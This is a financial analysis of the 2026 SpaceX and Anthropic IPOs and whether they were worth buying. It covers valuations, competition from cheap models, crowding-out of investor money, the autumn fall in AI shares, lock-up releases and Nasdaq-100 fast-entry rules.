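The most ambitious argument is about automation. OpenAI tells investors that it will be first to reach AGI and that the rewards will far exceed its current spending. If AI can do much of the work people now do, businesses could pay for it out of their wage bills, which are far larger than their software budgets. SpaceX's $26.5 trillion figure is hard to justify without assuming this kind of automation.

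AI could transform the economy without making these shares a good buy. If several laboratories can automate the same job, they will compete on price, and most of the benefit will go to their customers. An investor in AGI therefore has to believe both that it will arrive and that whoever builds it can keep charging a lot for it.

### The case against

The main threat to those charges is competition from cheap models. CNBC, quoted in The Week, warned that by the time the IPOs happened, the "central premise of their valuations may already be gone". The warning was wrong about the timing, or at least early. Six months later Anthropic sold its shares above the price range, with far more revenue than it had in May.

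Customers evidently still pay extra for the best models, at least for some work. A bank that uses Claude to write software may save more from fewer mistakes than from a lower price. The laboratories can also cut their own prices, as OpenAI did in the third quarter, when its revenue rose by almost half.

However, Anthropic's adjusted loss rose too, and cheap models probably do the most damage by lowering its margins, which would hurt shareholders even if it lost no customers. If Anthropic has to accept a 15% margin instead of 25%, it needs over $1 trillion of revenue to justify the IPO price. Singh reports that Anthropic has nearly $901 billion of infrastructure commitments, which limits its room to cut costs if its prices fall.

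SpaceX is somewhat better protected because it rents out chips, and cheap models run on chips too. But Anthropic's payments make up about two-thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue, so SpaceX would still suffer if cheaper rivals hurt Anthropic.

Another objection is that businesses are adopting AI too slowly. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, also quoted in The Week, noted that OpenAI aims for $280 billion of revenue in 2030, up from about $25 billion in May. To reach that target, OpenAI would need its customers to use AI across sales, finance, healthcare, human resources and logistics, but many are holding back because they doubt it is reliable enough for important decisions. Olson expects companies to adopt ChatGPT and Claude eventually, but says "the issue is how long that might take."

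Since then, OpenAI has reported that its revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, which would be unlikely if companies were resisting AI. But it still has to increase its annualised revenue sevenfold in about four years, and the customers who are easiest to win tend to sign up first.

Slow adoption would raise the revenue needed to justify the share price, even if all the customers came eventually, because investors want a return for each year they wait. Suppose Anthropic takes fifteen years, instead of ten, to reach the point where it is worth 25 times profit. An investor who wants 10% a year then needs it to have about $1 trillion of revenue, rather than $620 billion.

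Critics also bring up WeWork, the office-rental company that had to withdraw its listing in 2019. Private investors, including SoftBank's Masayoshi Son, had valued it at $47 billion and embraced its mission to "elevate the world's consciousness", but public investors weren't interested. The Financial Times writes that the episode still troubles some private investors.

Rob Hilmer of Goanna Capital told the newspaper that the comparison with WeWork "conflates a big company that was a terrible business" with three of the best companies ever. He has a point, but he also called the three "high-growth businesses", and WeWork was growing fast too. Its revenue roughly doubled in 2018, to about $1.8 billion. Its $47 billion valuation was about 26 times sales, a much lower multiple than SpaceX's when it listed.

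WeWork signed long leases on buildings and rented them out to customers who could leave at short notice. The AI laboratories' long commitments to buy compute create a similar mismatch. WeWork lost about a dollar for every dollar of revenue in 2018, and OpenAI loses more than that if pay in shares counts as a cost. Anthropic lost only three cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, so the comparison fits OpenAI's losses much better than Anthropic's. The comparison also implied that the public would refuse to buy the shares, which has already proved wrong for two of the three companies.

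### How expensive IPOs have performed

In Ritter's data on American IPOs, companies that had at least $100 million of sales and listed at more than 40 times sales trailed the market by 15.4% over the next three years, according to Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026).

That average comes from very few companies. Currency reports that only 14 of the 4,110 larger IPOs in the sample were so expensive, and that 12 of the 14 trailed the market. They had risen by 35.4% on average on their first day.

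Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs*, which also uses Ritter's data, gives a much worse figure. In it, companies above 40 times sales trailed the market by 58.5 percentage points over three years, after a first-day rise of 93.6%. The internet bubble probably explains the difference. A first-day rise that large is typical of 1999, when the median technology company to list closed its first day at 43 times sales (Ritter 2026, *Initial Public Offerings*). The worse figure is therefore more relevant to an investor who thinks 2026 resembles 1999.

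Leaving aside their multiples, large technology companies had surprisingly good returns in Ritter's data. The table below combines his figures with those from the previous year's edition of *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2025). All the returns start from the first day's closing price, so they exclude the first-day gain.

| IPOs | Number | Three-year return compared with the market |
|---|---|---|
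| All, 1980–2023 | 9,181 | –20.2 points |
| Sales of $1 billion or more | 835 | –1.8 points |
| Technology, sales over $100 million, without 1999–2000 | 963 | +13.7 points |
| The unprofitable ones among those 963 | 417 | +11.1 points |
| Sales of at least $100 million, priced above 40 times sales | 14 | –15.4 points |

SpaceX belongs in both the second row and the last. It was priced at more than 90 times trailing sales, which was over twice the threshold and, according to Currency, outside the sample's range. Its revenue has grown so quickly that by the third quarter its offer price was only 30 times annualised sales, which is a reason to hope it will be an exception. The two companies among the 14 that beat the market presumably grew quickly too.

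Anthropic is a closer case. Ritter counts only existing shares and uses trailing revenue, which puts Anthropic at about 29 to 33 times sales at its offer price and at most 39 at its first close, just short of the threshold for the group with the bad record. But he warns that leaving out promised shares can substantially understate a company's value, as it did with Facebook. Including them puts Anthropic right at the threshold.

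A separate Reuters analysis looked at the most valuable recent listings instead of the most expensive ones. Three-quarters of the 50 highest-valued IPOs of the past five years did worse than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to a summary in Traders Union's *SpaceX IPO outlook highlights risk of underperforming the U.S. market*. They returned 27% on average, against 53% for the index. Returns varied widely, with the chip designer Arm up about 400% and the electric carmaker Rivian down 82%.

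These companies were all far smaller when they listed than SpaceX or Anthropic, and a company's size limits how much its shares can rise. Ritter told Charles Schwab that Google was worth $28 billion at the end of its first day in 2004 and is now worth more than $4 trillion. If SpaceX grew by the same factor from its offer price, it would be worth about $250 trillion, nearly twice the value of all the world's public markets today.

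## Whether investors had enough money for all three

The idea of a race is based on the belief that investors have limited money for AI shares, so the first company to list leaves less for the others. That was why Art Hogan of B. Riley Wealth told ION Analytics that no company should want to be last. Mitchell Green of the investment firm Lead Edge Capital told Semafor that he admired SpaceX but wondered where investors would find the $75 billion it wanted to raise.

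If they were right, Anthropic should have found it harder to sell shares in November than SpaceX did in June. Smaller companies should have struggled to list at all, and shares like Nvidia's should have fallen as investors sold them to pay for the new ones. Anthropic sold its shares easily. Listings by smaller companies did slow down, and Nvidia's shares did fall, but there are better explanations for both.

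### The $8 trillion in money market funds

The best-known reply to these worries came in May from an unnamed investor in all three companies. Money market funds, which invest in very safe short-term debt and which people use much like savings accounts, held almost $8 trillion. The investor told the Financial Times that SpaceX's $75 billion was just 1% of that, so there was "cash on the sidelines ready to put to work". The $179 billion that SpaceX and Anthropic eventually raised was a little over 2% of it.

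Buying shares doesn't use up cash, so these sums, though correct, don't show much. If someone takes $1,000 out of a money market fund to buy SpaceX shares in the IPO, SpaceX has the $1,000. It might pay Nvidia for a chip, and Nvidia then has to keep the money somewhere, quite possibly in a money market fund. Money market funds could therefore still hold $8 trillion after the IPO.

This is also a problem for Hogan's side, since dollars that never leave the system can't run out. An IPO increases the number of shares that investors as a group have to own. They will own more only if they want more at today's price, or if prices fall until they do. Cambridge Associates, an investment adviser, described the limit on demand better than either side when it wrote of "finite risk budgets, portfolio capacity, and attention". For example, a pension fund that has decided to keep 60% of its money in shares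 can have plenty of cash and still not want more shares.

So the useful question is how far prices have to fall before investors agree to hold the extra shares.

### How far prices have to move

The traditional view is that large share sales hardly lower prices. If a share is worth the dividends it will eventually pay, a price below that is a bargain, and bargain hunters will quickly push it back up.

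*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) argues that there are far too few bargain hunters for this to work. Households hand their savings to institutions, many of which must keep a fixed portion in shares whatever the price. Hedge funds are freer to act, but they own less than 5% of the market and tend to sell in bad times. Koijen told Chicago Booth, his business school, that a large part of the market is therefore "not necessarily reacting to new information".

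For example, suppose one fund owns every share in existence, worth $80, along with $20 of bonds, and its rules require it to keep 80% in shares. A saver adds $1. The fund tries to buy shares with most of it, but nobody else has any to sell, so the dollar ends up in bonds. With $21 of bonds, the fund meets its 80% rule only if its shares are worth four times as much, or $84, so an inflow of 1% has raised share prices by 5%.

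An IPO has the opposite effect and lowers share prices. If a company sells the fund $1 of new shares, the fund has about $19 of bonds left, and share prices have to fall by about 6% to bring its shares back to 80% of the total. But the company will spend that dollar, and the size of the fall depends heavily on where the money goes next. If the people the company pays put it back into the fund, prices fall by only about 1%.

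Real markets have many kinds of investors, so Gabaix and Koijen measured the effect in US data from 1993 to 2018. They identified times when large investors bought or sold for reasons specific to those investors, then looked at how prices responded. In the 2023 version of the paper, they estimate that moving a dollar from bonds into shares raises the stock market's total value by about $5, and moving a dollar out lowers it by the same amount. Most standard models imply an effect about 100 times smaller.

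The $5 figure is uncertain. CXO Advisory gives a range of $3 to $8, depending on how the model is set up. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, started instead from how buy and sell orders build up in a market, and also found an effect of dollars rather than cents.

The US stock market was worth about $67 trillion in June, based on a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) that equated $4 trillion with 6% of the market. The $179 billion from the two IPOs is 0.27% of that total. If selling new shares affects prices as much as investors withdrawing the same amount, the market would fall by about 1.3%, or between 0.8% and 2.1% using the estimate's full range. This calculation is rough because the estimate was meant for something else. But Deutsche Bank strategists cited in the same column reached a similar figure from past IPO waves, putting the drag from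 the largest IPOs at about 1%.

A 1% fall is nearly $700 billion, several times what the two companies raised, so Hogan and Green had some reason to worry. But the American market can lose about that much on an ordinary bad day.

Other companies were meanwhile buying back their own shares. Goldman Sachs expected buybacks of $1.3 trillion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion of new shares. The new shares included those sold by companies that were already public, such as Alphabet, which sold about $85 billion. In Goldman's *Is the Surge in US IPOs a Warning Sign for Investors?* (2026), the IPO researcher Jay Ritter estimates that American companies normally return $1.6 trillion a year to shareholders, including about $600 billion in dividends, and that the two IPOs would take about 11% of the total. Goldman led both IPOs and earned fees from them, so its forecasts aren't disinterested, but Ritter's estimate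 doesn't depend on them.

In 2026, buybacks no longer clearly outweighed new shares. According to the Financial Times' *Wall Street’s IPO boom threatens era of shrinking US stock supply*, Goldman expected the net supply of shares to be almost flat, after shrinking since 2003. Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management puts the usual shrinkage at about 1% a year. If Gabaix and Koijen's $5 estimate applies to buybacks, this shrinkage could have added up to 5% a year to share prices, which have risen by roughly 12% a year since 2016. The true effect is probably smaller, because shareholders spend some of the cash they receive. Still, losing this support may matter more to the market than the IPOs. Ajay Rajadhyaksha of Barclays said the change would provide "a clean test case" of how much of the past decade's rally came from the falling number of shares.

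Investors have coped with much larger increases in the supply of shares. Lamont says the number of technology shares grew by 3% to 5% a year for several years in the 1990s, and prices kept rising. He doesn't think anyone knows how many new shares it would take to bring prices down.

### New shares as a warning sign

Even if investors can take on the new shares, a rush by companies to sell them may be a bad sign. In *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns*, Baker and Wurgler looked at how American companies raised money each year from 1927 to 1996. In a typical year, shares made up 21% of what they issued and debt made up the rest. When the proportion of shares was in its lowest quarter, below 14%, the stock market returned 14% on average over the following year. When it was in its highest quarter, above 27%, the market lost 6% on average.

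New shares pushing prices down can't easily explain such a large difference. In 1993, a record year at the time, new shares came to only 2.3% of the market's value. Baker and Wurgler tested several explanations that assume investors price shares correctly, and none explained the difference. They concluded that managers sell shares when prices are too high. If they are right, it doesn't matter who lists first or how much money is left, because every buyer in the rush is overpaying.

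The amount of new stock issued in 2026 gave some cause for concern. Axios' *SpaceX's arrival heralds a wave of new stock* (2026) reports that companies issued $389 billion of shares in the first quarter, before SpaceX had sold any. In Federal Reserve records going back to 1996, only early 2021 was higher, and the next highest total came in the first quarter of 2000, when the internet bubble peaked. The fund manager Richard Bernstein told the Financial Times that record new issues are "one of the classic signs of a bubble".

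But Baker and Wurgler's measure compares shares with debt, and AI companies have also been borrowing heavily. Lamont said in July that companies had issued "tons of debt" and not much equity, which would keep the measure low. Goldman's $1.1 trillion is only about 1.6% of the market, compared with 11.6% in 1929.

Ritter accepts that heavy share issuance predicts low returns, but says "like most indicators, it works about 52% of the time". He and Lamont agreed in July that 2026 wasn't yet an IPO wave, because so few companies were listing. Lamont said several huge IPOs would change his mind, and Anthropic's was the second, after SpaceX's. Lamont also looks for very large first-day gains as a sign of euphoria, but SpaceX's 19% and Anthropic's 17% were ordinary.

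SpaceX and Anthropic had chips to pay for, which gave them an obvious reason to sell shares besides a high price. Lamont agreed, but pointed out that the railways of the 1800s and the internet companies of the 1990s had needed money too, and their shareholders mostly did badly.

### The companies that didn't list

Even before the over-allotment options, SpaceX and Anthropic had together raised as much as the $156 billion that all American IPOs raised in 2021. Venture-backed companies accounted for 198 of the 2021 listings and raised $62.1 billion, according to Kyle Stanford's *Mega IPOs Could Threaten 2026 IPO Class* (2026). Stanford, a venture capital researcher at PitchBook, thought in March that the giant IPOs could encourage more of these companies to list, or could draw away money and attention and delay a recovery until 2027.

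The most quoted evidence for a delay is a remark Ali Ghodsi made to Bloomberg in June: "I just think this is a terrible year to go public." Ghodsi is chief executive of Databricks, a data company that investors had valued at $134 billion. The Next Web's *Databricks CEO calls 2026 “a terrible year to go public”* explains that he expected three companies trying to raise more than $200 billion to overshadow any other technology IPO.

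However, Ghodsi had also argued against going public in 2024. Contrary Research quotes him saying "it's dumb to IPO this year", which he blamed on the election, interest rates and inflation. Databricks could also easily afford to wait, as it had raised over $4 billion in December 2025 and its business was bringing in cash. He may well have been right about 2026, but Databricks would probably have stayed private anyway.

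September was worse for companies that did want to list. Goswami (2026), in *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious*, reported that the main AI investments were holding up while smaller deals ran into trouble. A week later Oura, which makes health-tracking rings, postponed its IPO. Primack (2026), in *Smart-ring maker Oura delays $2 billion IPO*, wrote that the window for listings was narrowing.

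Oura wanted to raise at most $2.2 billion, less than a fortieth of what investors gave Anthropic two months later. When it postponed its IPO, it claimed that demand was strong and blamed "uncertainty" in the market. Associated Press' *Smart ring maker Oura puts off initial public offering* (2026) cites the research firm Renaissance Capital, which found that the IPO market had started the year well but slowed in the third quarter. Renaissance attributed the slowdown to worries about AI spending, the return of interest rate rises and a jump in bond yields, though the timing would also fit crowding out, since the third quarter began less than three weeks after SpaceX's IPO.

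Oura also had problems of its own. In *Why Oura really pulled its IPO*, Chittum (2026) reports suspicions on Wall Street about its valuation, competition from Apple and the amount of stock that insiders wanted to sell. Nearly three-quarters of the shares on offer came from existing shareholders. Sellers like these can wait if investors offer too little, because they don't need the money by a particular date. So it is hard to tell from a postponed IPO whether investors lacked money or just disliked the price.

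The market for smaller IPOs was already weak in 2025. Stanford counted 17 start-ups worth over $1 billion that went public that year, and 14 of them listed below an earlier private valuation. SpaceX and Anthropic may have weakened the market somewhat further by taking up the time of banks and fund managers, but it is difficult to show that they did more than that.

### The autumn fall in AI shares

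The S&P 500 reached a record on 6 October, nearly four months after investors had paid for their shares in SpaceX's IPO, the largest in history up to then. The IPO therefore hadn't left investors short of money for other American shares.

Then AI shares fell sharply. From 6 October to 20 November, the day after Anthropic's first trade, the S&P 500 fell 11.6%, the Nasdaq Composite fell 17.9%, and Nvidia fell 47.5%, losing more than $2.5 trillion of market value (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). The fall spread well beyond technology because, according to Goldman, AI spending had produced about half of the year's growth in S&P 500 profits.

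The fall in AI stocks had several possible causes. "There hasn't been one moment," Alex Witten of the bank Nomura said in *Anthropic’s IPO Bust Deepens $4 Trillion AI Wipeout on Wall Street* (Lang and Goldfarb, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left after a scandal, and Reuters reported that the SEC was investigating the company's accounting. Voters in the November midterm elections backed moratoriums on new data centres. Both parties in Congress were considering tighter controls on chip exports, credit was harder to get, and investors increasingly doubted that AI spending could last.

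Some of these came too late to have started the fall. The elections and the Huang scandal came in November, about a month after the fall began, and the accounting investigation wasn't reported until 20 November. The scandal also can't explain why Intel lost half its value over much the same period. That leaves higher borrowing costs and doubts about AI spending, both of which Renaissance had named in September. Nvidia reported very strong demand for its chips and raised its revenue forecast for 2027, so its sales weren't the problem.

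Another theory was that investors were selling Nvidia to buy Anthropic. Wittenstein and Ren (2026) described the reasoning in June in *AI’s mega stock deals raise specter of more shares than buyers*: once investors could own the laboratories directly, they would sell the shares they had bought as substitutes for them. The investor with the $8 trillion argument had made a similar prediction in May, saying that the laboratories would have no trouble but that "it will permeate to the rest of the market".

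Events seemed to support this. By early June, the seven largest technology companies had lost over $1 trillion in market value since SpaceX published its prospectus, and the Financial Times reported warnings that investors were selling to pay for the new shares. In November, AI shares fell sharply on Anthropic's first day of trading. Watkins (2026) reports in *Stock market sell-off deepens as Anthropic slides* that shares in Anthropic's suppliers had been moving on even small news about the size or price of the sale.

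But the amounts are far too small. Gabaix and Koijen cite studies finding that moving a dollar out of one company's shares lowers the company's value by about a dollar, a much weaker effect than for the whole market. If everyone who bought shares in Anthropic's IPO had paid for them entirely by selling Nvidia, that $93.5 billion of selling would account for less than 4% of what Nvidia lost.

The same is true of the market as a whole. Lang and Goldfarb report that companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value in the week of Anthropic's listing. Even at the highest estimate, $8 for each dollar, the IPO would explain less than a fifth of that loss.

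The pattern of selling doesn't suggest that investors sold other shares to buy Anthropic's either. *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic’s record IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 92% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell on Anthropic's first day, including many that nobody would have bought as a substitute for Anthropic. Nvidia fell by 14% the next day, and *Anthropic’s $83 IPO* (Singh, 2026) puts the fall in its competitor AMD at about 13%. If investors had been selling chip makers to buy Anthropic, its shares should have risen, but they fell by 8.5%.

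Anthropic's IPO may have done some harm by worsening investors' mood rather than by using up their money. Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at Nationwide, called the IPO "a sentiment inflection point" because Anthropic's shares slid from the opening and took other AI shares down with them. The timing fits, since the Nasdaq was up after Anthropic's first trade and fell later that day. But a falling market would also have pulled Anthropic down, and two days of trading can't show which caused the other.

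### Selling above the range in a falling market

Investors were most likely to be short of money when Anthropic set its price on 18 November. They had bought SpaceX shares in June, and the Nasdaq had fallen about 11% since 6 October, reducing the value of their other shares. Anthropic still sold more shares than it had planned, at a price above its range.

James Reilly of Capital Economics took this as a sign that "different parts of the AI ecosystem no longer move as one". Chip makers depend on AI companies continuing to spend, and investors had begun to doubt that they would. Anthropic is one of the companies doing the spending, and its revenue was growing fast. An investor who had lost faith in the spending but not in AI might reasonably prefer Anthropic to Nvidia, in which case the fall in chip shares could even have helped the sale. But on 20 November, the day Reilly published, Anthropic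 and the chip makers all fell together.

Selling above the range is also a little less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic set the range on 10 November, five weeks into the fall in AI shares, when it had every reason to be cautious. Investors had the money but wouldn't pay the $2 trillion valuation that some of Anthropic's backers had hoped for in August, and the company listed at $1.5 trillion. Slower growth probably explains part of the difference, but the fall in AI shares must have lowered the valuation too.

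Anthropic was lucky with the date too. The Nasdaq fell another 7% over the next two days, and a company that had planned to price its IPO that Friday might well have had the same outcome as Oura.

OpenAI will have more competition for investors' money if it sells shares in 2027. Wittenstein and Ren cite a Goldman estimate from May that the giant IPOs would bring roughly $1 trillion of further shares to the market by then, as lock-ups end and insiders sell. That is more than five times what SpaceX and Anthropic raised. However, the insiders will have cash to reinvest, and some may buy OpenAI shares.

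## Share prices, lock-ups and index funds after the listings

After a large IPO, insiders become free to sell as their lock-ups end, which adds to supply. Index funds, which copy a stock market index instead of choosing shares, add to demand because they have to buy once the company joins the index. At SpaceX, far more shares have been freed for sale than index funds have had to buy. The lock-up had freed about 3.8 billion shares by early December, while index funds probably bought fewer than 50 million when the company joined the Nasdaq-100.

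### SpaceX's staged lock-up

SpaceX let insiders sell most of their shares in stages, some on fixed dates and some after quarterly results, rather than all at once after the usual 180 days, as Quartz (2026) reported from the prospectus in May. A Motley Fool table republished by Webull (2026) lists the percentage released at each stage, out of roughly 4.6 billion shares held mainly by employees and early investors.

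| Date | Trigger | Part of the pool | Shares freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2026 | Second-quarter results | 20% | 912 million |
| 20 August | Day 70 | 7% | 319 million |
| 9 September | Day 90 | 7% | 319 million |
| 24 September | Day 105 | 7% | About 319 million |
| 9 October | Day 120 | 7% | About 319 million |
| 22 October | Third-quarter results | 28% | About 1.3 billion |
| 24 October | Day 135 | 7% | About 319 million |
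| 8 December | Day 180 | The rest | Up to 797.6 million |

Both results-based releases came two trading days after SpaceX reported, so that investors had some time to read the figures before insiders could sell.

The August release could have been 50% larger. Insiders would have received another 10% of the pool if SpaceX had closed at or above $175.50, 30% above its $135 offer price, on five of the ten trading days ending on 6 August. According to *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026), it closed below $135 on all ten. The extra shares moved to the end of the release schedule, which is why the December release is up to 797.6 million shares instead of 328.4 million. The lock-up on those shares ends after the market closes on 8 December, and they were worth about $105 billion at the 4 December price.

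Under a standard lock-up, all 4.6 billion locked-up shares would have become available for sale on 8 December, about seven times as many as SpaceX sold in its IPO. Releasing them in stages spreads out the possible selling and makes trading more orderly, according to Reuters in BNN Bloomberg's *SpaceX to allow early share resale before usual six-month lock up* (2026). It also benefits insiders, who could sell a fifth of the shares after 55 days instead of waiting six months. Reuters noted that such terms were more common in the IPO boom of 2020 and 2021, when companies had the bargaining power to ask for them. The chip designer Cerebras, another of 2026's large listings, also got them.

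Musk accepted a stricter lock-up than usual. He can't sell for 366 days, until June 2027, with no early releases. All of his roughly 6.4 billion shares then unlock at once (Fortune, 2026). Some large institutional investors also agreed to wait longer than 180 days, with releases from February to August 2027. About 7.8 billion of SpaceX's 13.6 billion shares will still be locked up after 8 December.

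### What the price did when insiders could sell

SpaceX's shares were up 2.5% at $110.92 by noon on 6 August, the day of the first release, according to AP's *SpaceX shares rise even as company insiders get a chance to sell* (2026). But they had dropped nearly 14% the day before, and AP attributed the falls of the preceding days to investors expecting insiders to sell. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, which co-led the IPO, saw the release as a chance for others to buy.

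The shares fell at three later releases. On 20 August they were down about 3% to 5% in early trading, based on somewhat inconsistent figures in Webull's *SpaceX's Second Unlock Hits*. A Benzinga report carried by Live Terminal put the fall on 9 September at more than 4%, which exceeded the previous day's gain. On 22 October, the day of the largest release, the shares lost about 9%.

Jay Ritter told CNN that share prices fall "most of the time" when lock-ups expire, but can rise if insiders sell less than investors had feared.

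Four dates are too few to show that the releases caused the falls. The schedule had been public since May, so anyone who expected a fall could sell early, shifting some of the effect to before the release. The fall on 5 August may reflect such early selling. But SpaceX had reported its second-quarter results the previous evening, and its spending on AI was a good reason to sell regardless of the upcoming release.

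The October fall is just as hard to interpret, because SpaceX had reported its third-quarter results two days earlier and AI shares in general were already falling. SpaceX tied its two largest lock-up releases to its results, which makes it nearly impossible to separate the effect of the releases from that of the results.

If a share typically moves 4% a day in either direction, chance alone will often put the average of four such days two percentage points above or below zero. The finance researchers Laura Field and Gordon Hanka studied 1,948 lock-ups from 1988 to 1997 and found that prices fell by an average of about 1.5% over three days around the expiry, after adjusting for market movements. A fall of that size would take about $27 billion off SpaceX's market value, but it would be impossible to distinguish from the share's ordinary movements.

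Insiders don't necessarily sell their shares when a lock-up ends. About 197 million SpaceX shares traded on 22 October. Even if insiders had sold all of them, that would have been only 15% of the shares freed that day. Executives, directors and very large shareholders have to report their trades within days, but ordinary employees don't, so outsiders can't easily tell how many of the freed shares insiders have sold.

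### Anthropic's employees could sell on the first day

Anthropic let its staff sell 10% of their holdings on 19 November, the day trading began, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026). If they and the other insiders included in the arrangement had sold all 315 million shares they were allowed to, the float would have grown by 28% that day.

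SpaceX's staff couldn't sell the shares they already held until August. This initially protected people who bought SpaceX in June from most insider selling, while those who bought Anthropic on its first day had no such protection. But Anthropic's early release meant that some of the selling happened when demand was strongest. It also gave employees less reason to sell at the next opportunity, since some had already raised the money they wanted for a house or a tax bill.

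In August, two months before the public prospectus, Anthropic was considering lock-ups longer than the customary 180 days, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Longer lock-ups could be compatible with letting staff sell early, since SpaceX did both for different groups of shareholders.

The largest outside shareholders matter more for the share price than the staff do. Dina, citing Bloomberg, puts Amazon's stake at nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google's at about 14%. Each stake is larger than the entire IPO. Neither company is short of cash, and both sell compute to Anthropic, so they have less reason to sell their shares quickly than a venture capital fund that has to return money to its own investors.

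### How a new company joins an index

The Nasdaq-100 is an index of 100 of the largest non-financial companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track it, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). When Nasdaq adds a company, funds that copy the index have to buy the company's shares regardless of price.

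New companies once had to wait two years to join. Nasdaq cut this to three full months in 2012, not counting the month of listing, according to Invesco's *An evolving index for an evolving market*. Invesco runs QQQ, the best-known fund that tracks the index. In 2026 Nasdaq changed the rules again, shortly before the IPOs:

| | Before May 2026 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Three full months | 15 trading days for the very largest companies |
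| Minimum float | 10% of shares | None |
| Weight in the index | Value of all listed shares | The same, but no more than three times the value of the float |

To qualify for the faster route, called fast entry, a company must rank among the index's 40 largest members by total market value at the end of its seventh day of trading. Nasdaq doesn't have to remove another company to make room, so the index can temporarily hold more than 100 companies (Nasdaq, *Index Methodology Change Log*, 2026). Fast entry has no profit requirement, which helps companies that are spending heavily on AI.

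SpaceX joined on 7 July, immediately after its fifteenth trading day. It would have failed the old float test because less than 5% of its shares were tradable at the time. The August release raised that figure to more than 12%.

Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. It would normally have entered on 11 December, but MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that Nasdaq is adding it with the changes from the index's annual review. OpenAI could use the same route if it lists on Nasdaq, since even its last private valuation would easily put it in the top 40.

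The S&P 500 has traditionally been harder to enter. It has required a year of trading, and a profit both in the latest quarter and over the last four quarters combined. Under those rules, SpaceX couldn't join before June 2027 or Anthropic before November 2027.

### How many shares the funds must buy

Index funds own a similar proportion of most large companies in an index, so their demand for a company's shares depends on its total size, even if only a small float is available to trade. Without some limit, the funds could need to buy much of that float.

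Nasdaq (2026) illustrates its new limit with a company worth $1 trillion that has sold 6% of its shares. Suppose the company has 10 billion shares at $100 each, so the float is 600 million shares, worth $60 billion. Nasdaq weights the company as if it were worth three times its float, or $180 billion, which was about 1% of the index in March 2026. If the funds tracking the index have $600 billion, they need to buy $6 billion of the company's stock, or 60 million shares.

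Those 60 million shares are 0.6% of the company but 10% of the float. In a company whose shares all trade freely, the same funds would own about 3.3% of the float. Nasdaq's limit therefore lets index funds hold up to three times their usual proportion of the float. Nasdaq had first proposed a limit of five times the float, which would have raised the 10% to nearly 17%. With no limit, the funds would have needed more than half of the float.

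Estimates for the actual companies are lower relative to the float. Razomua.media's *SpaceX enters Nasdaq 100 just 15 trading days after IPO* put the forced buying of SpaceX at $4.3 billion. The fund analyst Dave Nadig had earlier estimated about $7 billion.

Inquisitr cites market estimates that index funds would buy roughly $6 billion of Anthropic shares, including $4.5 billion by QQQ. *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of about $4.6 billion. At the closing price on 3 December, these sums would buy 38 million to 50 million shares, at most a sixth of the number that staff and other insiders were allowed to sell on the first day.

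The funds keep buying after their first purchase, because Nasdaq reviews floats every quarter and a company's weight rises as lock-ups end. Morningstar's *Why SpaceX’s earnings will likely be followed by a wave* predicted that this would increase SpaceX's weight in index funds significantly. In Nasdaq's own example, a company's float grows from 500 million shares to 750 million between two reviews. If the funds hold about a tenth of the float, as before, they would have to buy about 25 million of the 250 million newly freed shares. Insiders who wanted to sell the rest would have to find other buyers.

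The limit no longer applies once a third of a company's listed shares are in the float, because Nasdaq then counts all of them. SpaceX has probably passed that point, since its IPO and lock-up releases had made more than half of its roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares tradable by late October. Index funds may therefore have to buy more SpaceX shares in December, just after the last lock-up release of the year.

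### Are retirement savers buying out the insiders?

Critics thought the new rules benefited insiders at the expense of people who save for retirement through index funds. The Deep Dive's *Did Nasdaq Rewrite Its Index Rules for SpaceX?* argued that insiders could now sell to index funds while the shares still traded at an IPO premium. Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, drew attention to similar criticism. Ultumus, which sells index data, said in *Nasdaq playing fast and loose with the rules* that the passive investor had been cast as "the patsy".

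Kevin Moss, co-creator of the Private Shares Fund, told Reuters that most people would end up owning SpaceX "without ever deciding to" (Valetkevich, McGee and Chauhan, *What's next for SpaceX stock after IPO blastoff*). He also saw a benefit, because ordinary savers previously had no access to such companies.

Nasdaq has a conflict of interest. It runs the Nasdaq-100 and earns fees from companies that list on its exchange, and quick entry to the index is a reason to list there. According to MarketWatch, a place in the index has motivated some companies to switch exchanges. Nasdaq adopted the changes on 30 March, two days before SpaceX filed its draft prospectus, though it had begun consulting on them in February.

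Nasdaq replies that companies now list when they are larger and more mature, that heavy trading quickly establishes a fair price for them, and that other index providers already have fast entry. It said asset managers and the people who run index funds were "mostly supportive", according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX, Big IPOs Are Set to Gain Fast Entry to Nasdaq 100* (2026). Nasdaq's own summary of the consultation (2026) also recorded objections that a shorter wait could direct index money into "unproven or overvalued securities".

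Nasdaq's best argument is that the old float rule treated similar companies very differently. A company with a 9% float couldn't join the index, but one with an 11% float joined at its full listed value, about nine times the value of its float. The new limit is stricter than the old rule for companies with floats between 10% and a third. It is looser only for companies with floats below 10%, which included SpaceX when it joined.

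Its argument about prices is weaker, because SpaceX had traded for only 15 days when the funds bought and its share price was still far from settled. The price fell from about $162 in early July, according to Fortune, to about $108 a month later.

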